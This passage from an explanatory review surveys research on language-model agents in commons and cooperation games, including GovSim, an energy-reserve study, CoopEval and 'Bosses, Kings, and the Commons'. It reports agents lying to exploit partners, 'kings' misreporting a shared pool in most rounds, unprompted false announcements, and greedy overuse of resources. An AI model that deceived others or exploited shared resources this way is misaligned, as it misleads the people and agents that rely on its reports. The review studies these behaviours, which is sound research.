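Its private surplus would be *x*(18 − 0.25*x* − 0.25*Y*). The difference reward subtracts another 0.25*xY*, exactly the loss its tokens cause the other programs. The program's best choice brings the total to 36, as it does under the team reward. A ninth token still lowers its reward by about 14, but the others' experiments now typically change its reward by only about 11, so it needs roughly a twelfth as many trials to detect the effect of its own choice.

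The designer must work out, for each agent, what the group would have earned without it. That takes one line of algebra in the token game, but in hide-and-seek it would mean replaying games with the agent missing or estimating how they would have gone.

Neither reward is available when the agents have different owners. A fishing company can instruct its own boats to maximize the fleet's profit, but it cannot reprogram a rival's boats, and it would lose by changing only its own. If only one of the eight programs had the team reward, it would put in nothing and the other seven would take more, as they do when one user stays out to protect the resource. The owners would need a contract or a regulator to make everyone change together, so they would still face the original commons problem.

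### Training agents to cooperate

Studying a commons is harder to distinguish from training through interaction when the aim of training is cooperation. Leibo and colleagues treat the tragedy of the commons as a source of new tasks for learners. A group that overuses a pasture has a reason to invent a rule. The rule needs enforcement, which each member would prefer to leave to the others, and if the group hires guards, somebody has to watch the guards. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this sequence of problems could drive learning as competition does, though a group might get stuck at the first step.

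A more direct approach is to train agents in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two language models divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither player knows at first which value it has. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their claims total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their claims.

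If the two players always give every coin to the one who values it more, they earn 100 a round between them, or 50 each on average as the roles change. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and earn only 27.5 on average. Models that Piche and colleagues trained on private rewards also earned 27.5, while models trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9. But when the two kinds played each other, the privately rewarded models earned 50.6 and the others only 17.5. The models trained on the summed reward had learned to cooperate with each other but not to protect themselves against a greedy partner.

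Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that had already done well in the open apple field. It makes an agent more likely to help its partner when recent play has gone well for the agent, and less likely when it has gone badly. Models trained this way earned an average of 41.6 with each other. Against greedy models, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0, so they lost little.

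The researchers also froze one of these models and trained a new model against it for private reward. The new model learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most reward. When the frozen model was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI set to a low level of reasoning, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more.

The training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried a different family of models with the same settings, all three runs broke down. The results also cover only two-player games, where an agent can punish a cheater without hurting anyone else.

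Agents with private rewards can also learn to cooperate if their actions influence what others learn. Shoham and colleagues give an example in which one player earns 1 more by choosing "down" than "up", whatever his partner does. If he keeps choosing "down", his partner learns to reply "left" and he earns 2, but if he keeps choosing "up", his partner learns to reply "right" and both earn more, with his own reward rising to 3. An independent learner treats other agents as part of its surroundings, so it cannot deliberately teach them.

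Training agents against varied partners may be enough to make them influence one another in this way. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with random rules, and had to work out how its partner behaved from the partner's moves. The agents learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against other learners or knew from the start whom they were facing.

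Weis and colleagues tested an explanation for this step by step. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, and another agent can exploit this by drawing it into cooperation and keeping the larger share. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A developer can choose training partners without controlling anyone else's rewards, so this avoids the main obstacle to team rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents another method that aims for cooperation without changing rewards or letting agents pick their partners, in which an agent models its opponent.

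### Cooperation with new partners

Agents that cooperate perfectly in training can fail with strangers because they learned different conventions. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, two players earn 1 each if they choose the same letter and nothing otherwise. If one pair learns to choose *a* and another learns to choose *b*, each pair does as well as possible, but a player from one pair earns nothing with a player from the other. MacQueen and Wright report that two agents can do much worse together than with their own training partners even when their training runs differed only in the random numbers they used. They also cite DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy through self-play and did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played more like people.

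Agents can free-ride even when they share a goal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, attribute failures to collaborate with unfamiliar partners partly to free-riding during training. If one agent does most of the work, its partner can earn the shared reward without learning to do its part, and then does poorly when paired with a different agent. They trained agents to guard against partners that behave unexpectedly, and report that these agents collaborated reliably with unfamiliar partners, including in a task for language models.

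## Experiments with language-model agents sharing a resource

The agents in the apple field needed hundreds of games to learn how to harvest. A language model can join a commons game at once, because researchers can describe the situation in words and treat its written reply as its move. Groups of language-model agents have often ruined the resource too. Private rewards may be the cause, as they are for the ten herders. But an agent may instead ruin the resource because it plans badly or misunderstands how the resource renews, in which case changing its reward might not help.

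### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a game of this kind that several other groups have since reused. They called it GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of one language model play fishers on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once.
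2. A "mayor" run by the program announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch any more fish. Otherwise the game lasts twelve months. The instructions tell each agent to earn as much as it can for itself over the long run, and don't mention when the game will end.

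The group can catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, because the remaining 50 double and refill it. Each agent then gets 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get an average of 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. The sustainable catch is always half the stock, so it falls to 8 tons each if the lake holds only 80.

Under these rules, selfish agents can reach either an equilibrium that preserves the lake or one that ruins it. Suppose that four agents take 10 tons each. The fifth could take the remaining 60 at once, or keep taking 10 a month. Restraint is worth 10/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so it is at least as good as taking everything if δ is at least 5/6, about 0.83. A smaller excess is more tempting, but the mayor's report would reveal who took it. If the fifth agent expects the others to ask for the whole lake, it does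 best to ask for the whole lake too.

### The scores of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. They also retold the game with shepherds on a pasture and with factory owners who pollute a river, keeping the mathematics the same. They ran each version five times, and the table shows in how many of those runs the resource lasted all twelve months. The GPT models come from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Qwen from Alibaba and Llama from Meta.

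| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Llama-3-70B and several other models, including Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run. The agents do not talk until after the first harvest, so these groups failed before they could reach an agreement.

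The incentives are the same in every version, so they alone can't explain the differences in the table. Claude 3 Opus usually preserved the pasture but never sustained the river past the first month. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to think only about fish, while the other versions involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

Some groups that preserved the lake were too cautious. GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, although they could have caught 120. In one conversation, an agent proposed a limit of 40 tons a month for the whole group when the lake could support 50.

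These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the lake game three times per model and found that the same models passed and failed as before. They also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, which preserved the lake and earned nearly the maximum. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could also sustain the resource, contradicting Piatti and colleagues' conclusion that only the largest models could.

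### Careless partners and a greedy newcomer

Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of agents running different models on the lake. When all five agents ran GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, they emptied the lake in the first month. A single GPT-4o-mini agent grouped with four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in only one of three runs. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month.

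The timing of the discussion helps explain this. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, the 40 tons left grow back to 80, so the group still has time to talk and recover. If several agents overfish heavily in the first month, too little may be left by the time anyone objects. A careful majority also did not always protect the lake, which lasted less than four months on average when one GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of GPT-4 Turbo.

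Piatti and colleagues added a greedy agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on how to share the resource. They told the newcomer that it wanted to make money, was willing to break rules and did not care whether any fish remained in the future. Across the three versions, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and the average catch per agent from 66 to about 35.

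With the newcomer present, the group lasted the full year in every lake run but in none of the pasture or river runs. In one lake run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then reduced it after the discussion.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of greed. The newcomer's instructions made it impatient as well as selfish, and a selfish agent that cared about next year's income might have behaved better. Unlike the original groups, the other four agents were also told that they cared about their village and its people, which may have helped them resist the newcomer and limited the damage.

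### What discussion changed

To measure the effect of discussion, Piatti and colleagues had four of the better models play without it. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. Survival time fell by about one month on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The averages combine versions with very different results. GPT-4o's agents preserved the lake for the full year with or without discussion, but the share of excessive catches was under 1% with discussion and 32% without it. On the river, its agents lasted 9.2 months with discussion and only 2.4 without it. Some groups of agents running on other models lasted longer when they could not talk. Discussion had a more consistent effect on people in the Indiana experiments.

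The models also talked differently from the students in Indiana, who scolded cheats. Most of what the models wrote was negotiation or information, such as proposals for a limit, and only about 1% was excuses or punishment. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided mentioning it. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 Turbo sorted the messages into categories, and one of the researchers agreed with it in 72 of 100 cases.

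### A moral question or an answer to the arithmetic?

In philosophy and psychology, "universalization" means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues thought this might help agents see the long-term effects of overfishing. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The program filled in the amount, which was 10 tons when the lake was full.

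Groups given this sentence lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units. Claude 3 Haiku went from emptying the lake in the first month to preserving it for the full year in all five runs. In Curvo and colleagues' replication, GPT-4o-mini improved in the same way and earned the maximum.

The sentence is a request to consider what everyone does, but it also includes the sustainable catch. Silverio and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the request and the number, and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number. Prompts with explicit numbers also did better than abstract ethical ones. The agents' private rewards stayed the same, so many of the earlier failures probably happened because the agents didn't work out a safe catch or didn't use it.

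Piatti and colleagues tested each of these abilities separately with 150 short problems. In the lake scenario, GPT-3.5 calculated the sustainable catch correctly 61% of the time when the question said that everyone caught the same amount, but only 1% of the time when it had to make that assumption itself. Llama-3-70B scored 100% and 76% on the same two questions. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time.

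Llama-3-70B could therefore do the calculation but seldom acted on it. This might be poor planning, since a model may not calculate a limit unless asked to. The instructions also still mentioned four other fishers, so the agent may have predicted that they would take the fish. The test would need to remove the other fishers to distinguish these explanations.

Models that did better on the problems also preserved the resource for longer. The correlation was strongest for choosing a sustainable catch, where scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. But more capable models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation doesn't show which ability matters.

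### Four households and an energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a more controlled test, with four copies of one model and no communication. Each agent manages the electricity of a household that generates a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if the household stores its whole surplus in its battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, so the four households together lack 11 kWh a night.

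Agents can draw the missing power from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. The reserve renews according to the logistic curve, so it stops renewing once it is empty. Each round, an agent decides how much of its surplus to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much to draw at night and how much of its demand to switch off, up to 3 kWh. If the agents ask for more than the reserve holds, the program cuts all their requests in the same proportion, and they have to buy the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also reduces how much the reserve can hold.

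The instructions tell each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. They explain that the reserve is shared and that drawing it down heavily can harm everyone, but they don't tell the agent to preserve it. The agents can't see one another's choices, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

In four conditions, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only how fast the reserve renewed. Its peak renewal was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, so demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak. They set the models to a low level of reasoning for these conditions, then repeated the scarcest one with more reasoning and added a sixth condition with faster renewal and higher demand. They ran each condition ten times with each of three models, for a total of 180 runs.

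Their main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half of capacity, where renewal is greatest, as a fraction of that level. The gap would be 0 if the reserve never fell below half of capacity, and 0.5 if it stayed at 15 kWh throughout a run when half of capacity was 30 kWh.

| Model | Demand 0.8 times peak renewal | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
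| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew fast enough to meet their needs, and depleted it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 low-reasoning runs ended a night with the reserve at or below 0.5 kWh. This hurt the agents later in the same run, as they bought at least 93% of their grid power in the last twelve rounds.

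More reasoning helped only one of the three models. Gemini's gap fell by more than three quarters, while the changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance. Even Gemini's reserve fell below half of capacity on average. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, another replication of GovSim, however, found that reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts but cost more to run. Extra reasoning may help more when agents know that the fish in a lake double than when they have to guess a reserve's exact renewal rule.

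The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve by modestly reducing their electricity use. In the scarcest condition, demand exceeds peak renewal by 1.83 kWh a night. If each of the four households used 0.46 kWh less a night, they would close this gap, apart from a small allowance for wear. Once the reserve is empty, each household has to do without its full 2.75 kWh or buy it from the grid.

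Grok's agents appear to have made no such sacrifice. Over the first twelve rounds, they requested an average of 1.11 times peak renewal. After allowing for the initial charge in their batteries, four agents that asked every night for all the power they lacked would have requested the same amount. Grok's gaps also hardly varied between runs, as one would expect if its agents followed a fixed rule. GPT's agents requested slightly less, 1.04 times peak renewal, and took longer on average to empty the reserve.

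### Would selfish users have drained it?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with computed users who faced the same conditions. In one calculation, a planner chose a policy for all four households to maximize their combined service. In the other, each user maximized only its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, even these selfish users kept the reserve at or above half of capacity in all four main conditions. With a factor of 0.90, they depleted it under scarcity, and their gaps were 0.356 and 0.582, close to Grok's.

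A rough calculation shows why a small difference in patience matters so much. Suppose the reserve is half full and doesn't wear out, the batteries are empty, and three households switch off 0.46 kWh every night. If the fourth refuses, the reserve shrinks slowly at first, then faster, and is empty after about 21 nights. The fourth household gives up nothing during those nights, but must give up 2.75 kWh every night afterwards, six times the 0.46 kWh it refused to switch off. Refusing is worthwhile only if the discount factor δ is low enough that δ²¹ is less than 1/6, which means δ must be below about 0.92.

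The models therefore behaved more like impatient users than like patient ones driven to overuse by private rewards. The comparison shows that even selfish users could have avoided depletion. But it does not show that the models discount the future, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that it does.

The results with faster renewal make impatience a less convincing explanation. Demand was again 1.2 times peak renewal, and the models' gaps were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.72. The computed selfish users had a gap of only 0.19, even at a discount factor of 0.90. For impatience to explain their gaps, the models would have to be much more impatient in this condition than in the others. If the models simply asked for all the power they lacked, depletion would follow in both cases without any change in patience.

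The agents may also have misunderstood the reserve. Their instructions said that it received "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true only above half of capacity. The reserve started at exactly half, and below that level drawing it down reduces the inflow. The agents saw the expected inflow for the current round but received no record of earlier rounds, so they could not see the inflow falling. The computed users planned with the exact rule.

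Selfish users could also have reached a worse equilibrium than the one in the calculation. Suppose that three households never switch anything off. The fourth can save the reserve only by cutting its own use by 1.83 kWh every night. If it doesn't, the reserve runs dry after about nine nights, and the household then has to do without 2.75 kWh a night. At a discount factor of 0.95, letting the reserve run dry gives it a slightly smaller total loss. An agent that expected no restraint from the others could therefore have had a selfish reason not to cut back, even though all four would have been much better off sharing the cuts.

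### Tests that could separate the causes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between agents planning poorly, misunderstanding how the resource renews, and failing to coordinate. Each possible cause suggests a different change to the experiment.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Private rewards | Tell every agent to maximize the group's total and leave the rest unchanged | The group now preserves the resource |
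| Poor planning | Give one agent the whole resource, with the renewal rule explained | The agent still ruins it |
| Misunderstanding renewal | Explain the exact rule to the whole group | The group now preserves the resource |
| Failure to coordinate | Tell each agent truthfully that the others will hold back if it does | The agents now hold back |

The test with one agent would be especially useful because that agent would bear all the damage it does. If it still drained the reserve, private rewards couldn't be the reason. In the energy game, one copy of the model could manage all four households, which would keep total demand the same. Perolat and colleagues ran such a test with their apple-picking learners, but neither GovSim nor the energy study includes one.

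A collapse can also have more than one cause. If an agent drained the reserve when acting alone, that would show poor planning, but better planners might still overuse a shared reserve. If the agent preserved the reserve alone but four copies of it did not, the remaining possible causes would be private rewards and a failure to coordinate. Testing the copies with a group reward would help to separate these two causes, though not perfectly, since agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate.

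The evidence suggests that the weaker models in GovSim overused the resource because they planned poorly or misunderstood how it renews, rather than because their rewards were private. Telling them the sustainable catch often prevented a collapse, even though each agent still earned only from its own fish. The energy study is less conclusive because its agents overused the reserve only when demand exceeded peak renewal, which fits every explanation in the table.

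### How far the results reach

Language models learn from text that contains many warnings about overfishing, so a group that preserves the lake may be repeating a lesson instead of working out the consequences. Results can change with the story, as Curvo and colleagues found when they replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish builds up, in a version they describe as mathematically equivalent. Of eleven models they tested in both versions, three preserved the lake for the full year in every run, while eight kept the house habitable. Some agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but none did so on the lake. Curvo and colleagues also suggest that the agents may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

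The instructions can cue behaviour more directly. GovSim tells its agents to think of their long-run income, which may encourage restraint, while the energy study tells its agents to keep their own household supplied, which may encourage them to cover that night's shortage first. Following such an instruction does not necessarily reveal a lasting preference. Repeating both experiments with several wordings would show how much the results depend on the prompt.

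The computed users in the energy study are approximate too. They follow fixed rules, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they need, even as the reserve falls. The search for an equilibrium stopped when it found no change that would improve a user's result by more than about 5%, so a better choice may have existed. The calculation also assumes that the game never ends, whereas the models played 24 rounds. But the models were not told the number of rounds, and they began to overdraw well before the end.

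None of these experiments tested the flagship models of late 2026. The energy study included two models from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still used GovSim with GPT-4.1 and other older models. Newer models may well calculate a sustainable catch more reliably, which should prevent many of the failures seen in 2024. But an agent that calculates well can also work out when it would gain by taking more than its share, so this improvement would not remove a conflict between private rewards and the group's interest.

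## Experiments that change the rules for language-model agents

People in the Indiana experiments did far better when they could talk and choose their own fines. Piatti and colleagues found that discussion also reduced overuse among the language-model agents fishing in GovSim, though less reliably. Other researchers have since added fines, contracts, votes and kings to experiments with language-model agents, while each agent still earned its own private reward.

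### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of one model a choice between two groups. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picks a group, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to the group's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members. In one group, members then get 20 more tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token as a reward or takes 3 away as a punishment. The agents can't talk, and the program shuffles their names every round, so none can build a reputation.

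This is a public-goods game, but the agents face the same incentive as the herders. If all seven agents join one group, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 to its contributor, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens better off. If the other six each spend one token to punish that agent, it loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But each of the six is better off leaving the punishment to the others.

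The results are therefore evidence about whether agents will give something up for a group, and whether they will also give something up to make others contribute. They are only weak evidence about how agents would manage a stock, because the project starts over every round. Greed in one round does no lasting damage, and agents don't have to work out how much is safe to take.

The table shows results for conventional models and for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game five times per model, but only once each for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting.

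| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini (medium) | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
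| o3-mini (low) | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People who played the original version of this game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Each punishment destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three taken away, while a reward only moves tokens between agents. Punishment may be why o3-mini at its high setting earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed.

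Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models towards choices that are rational for each agent but harmful to the group. Some of the agents' explanations fit this conclusion, such as one o1-mini agent's statement that its best strategy without sanctions was to free-ride. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the conventional models in other ways besides how long they reason. Also, o3-mini's average contribution went up when it reasoned more.

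### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making cooperation rewarding. They tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, where two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. They told every agent to maximize its own points and ran each combination of models, game and rules three times.

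Without any added rule, the newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. These results make it harder to attribute the selfishness to reasoning alone. The instructions may also matter, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Each added rule can give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate:

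- **Repetition.** The same two agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, cooperating earns 10 points on average over the whole game, and betraying it at once earns 7.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see each new partner's recent record. The sum is the same as for repetition, provided that future partners punish a betrayal that did them no harm.
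- **Mediator.** Agents can let a program choose for them. It cooperates if both have delegated and defects if only one has. An agent that delegates never earns less than it would by choosing for itself, and it earns 2 instead of 1 when its partner delegates too.
- **Contract.** The agents agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Betraying a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is best whatever the other does.

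Agents had to write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then vote on one another's proposals. In theory, all four rules can support full cooperation, but under any of them, all the agents can also remain stuck defecting.

The table shows each model's average score against the whole mix of models. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

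| Model | No added rule | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
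| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best on average, but some models benefited more than others. With contracts, Gemini earned more than it would have under full cooperation, which is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude was sometimes too generous and did much better with a mediator. GPT-4o did best under plain repetition. It often failed to delegate, and sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" after working out which choice was best.

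Reputation did worst. Models defected at least 80% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, even though that partner might have been punishing another defector. A fuller record, which also showed what a partner's earlier partners had done, could have helped models tell whether it was, but the average score fell further, to 0.23, when they had this record.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The average score rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediators and contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no added rule. The calculation changes only how common each model is, and the models themselves do not learn. The result suggests that competition between agents can strengthen cooperation when the rules reward it.

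Cooperation can fail even without a temptation to cheat. In the stag hunt, an additional game, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium, in which both cooperate.

### Rules that the agents vote for

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a resource that can run out, which none of CoopEval's games has. The agents share a lake where the fish population grows logistically. Each agent decides how hard to fish and must eat a fixed amount every round, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much. The agents aren't told the payoff formula and have to learn from what happens. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they see how a few others have done. At the end of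 each round, they propose rules in ordinary language and vote for one.

A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. To find out what kept runs from ending early, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents, or both. They did this with three models, on lakes where the stock grew slowly or quickly, and with agents that started out altruistic, selfish or mixed. They ran each combination ten times.

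Groups with neither voting nor information about others lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Information alone raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. The overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for groups that had both, so seeing how others fared seems to have made voting less effective. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied whoever had done well recently, who may have been the ones overfishing the lake. Selfish groups with voting but no information about others lasted 38.2 rounds.

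The benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, and those of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.3. In the main experiment, which compared seven models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest on the fast-growing lake. It adjusted its rules as it learned, whereas GPT-4o barely changed its target for fishing effort. Some smaller models that started out altruistic fished so little that agents starved.

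Ostrom's design principles also call for users to help make the rules. These experiments lasted at most 50 rounds, while a village can keep a rule for centuries.

### Bosses and kings

The agents in all these games have equal power, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

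In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, the last agent to choose can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, only the king sees the size of the pool, and it can tell the others any figure. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models tested.

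| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A selfish king has little reason to ruin the pool early. Suppose the other three take $45 and leave $75. The king earns 25 by taking it all and 18.75 by taking nothing. If it takes nothing, the pool refills and the king can earn 18.75 again next round. Taking it all therefore gains 6.25 once and gives up all later income. Agents knew how many rounds remained, and in the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah traces, the king took little until the last round.

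When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took nearly everything in the first round, so private reward alone doesn't explain the collapse. Inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain it either, because the same model chose a sustainable amount on all 50 separate questions about how much an agent could safely take.

GPT-4o-mini agents working under a boss took more than their sustainable share 59% of the time, but they never did so in the equal game. They may have expected the boss to take whatever they left.

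Kings gave a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which should make the others take less. GPT-4o's king understated it in every round and took 48% of what the others left, instead of 30%. The agents could not reply to a king, punish it or replace it, so the experiment shows what unchecked power can do but not which checks would work.

### When announcements can be false

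Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested announcements among agents of equal standing. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armies for up to 40 rounds and can attack their neighbours to seize industry. Industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The researchers deceived the agents by saying green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss.

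The first 96 runs were exploratory, one for each combination of conditions. Later runs concentrated on settings where the biosphere started out large, and in some of them agents announced whom they planned to attack next. The biosphere ran out in 7% of runs with announcements and 40% of runs without them. But fewer agents survived in the runs with announcements (35%, compared with 65% without), and attacks were slightly more frequent (334 per run, compared with 303).

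Communication therefore helped preserve the biosphere, but more agents were eliminated. The two results may be connected, because eliminated agents stop using the biosphere, and every battle destroys military forces that would have drawn on it. The apple field recovered in a similar way when agents learned to remove one another from play.

Agents made false announcements even when nobody had told them they could lie. Explicit permission to lie mainly added bluffs and diversions. When agents had no record of one another's honesty, survival was 40% with permission and 26% without it. The biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without such a record and in none of the runs with one. The benefit of communication therefore depended partly on whether agents could compare what others said with what they did.

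### Are the models reciting what they have read?

Like GovSim's fishers, these agents may be repeating lessons from their training text. If so, a change of wording might change their behaviour. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it in all five.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a community project. This barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's contributions, which went from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens. The wording had a larger effect on o1-mini, whose share of contributions of 5 tokens or less fell from 69% to 46%. The test used only one run per model.

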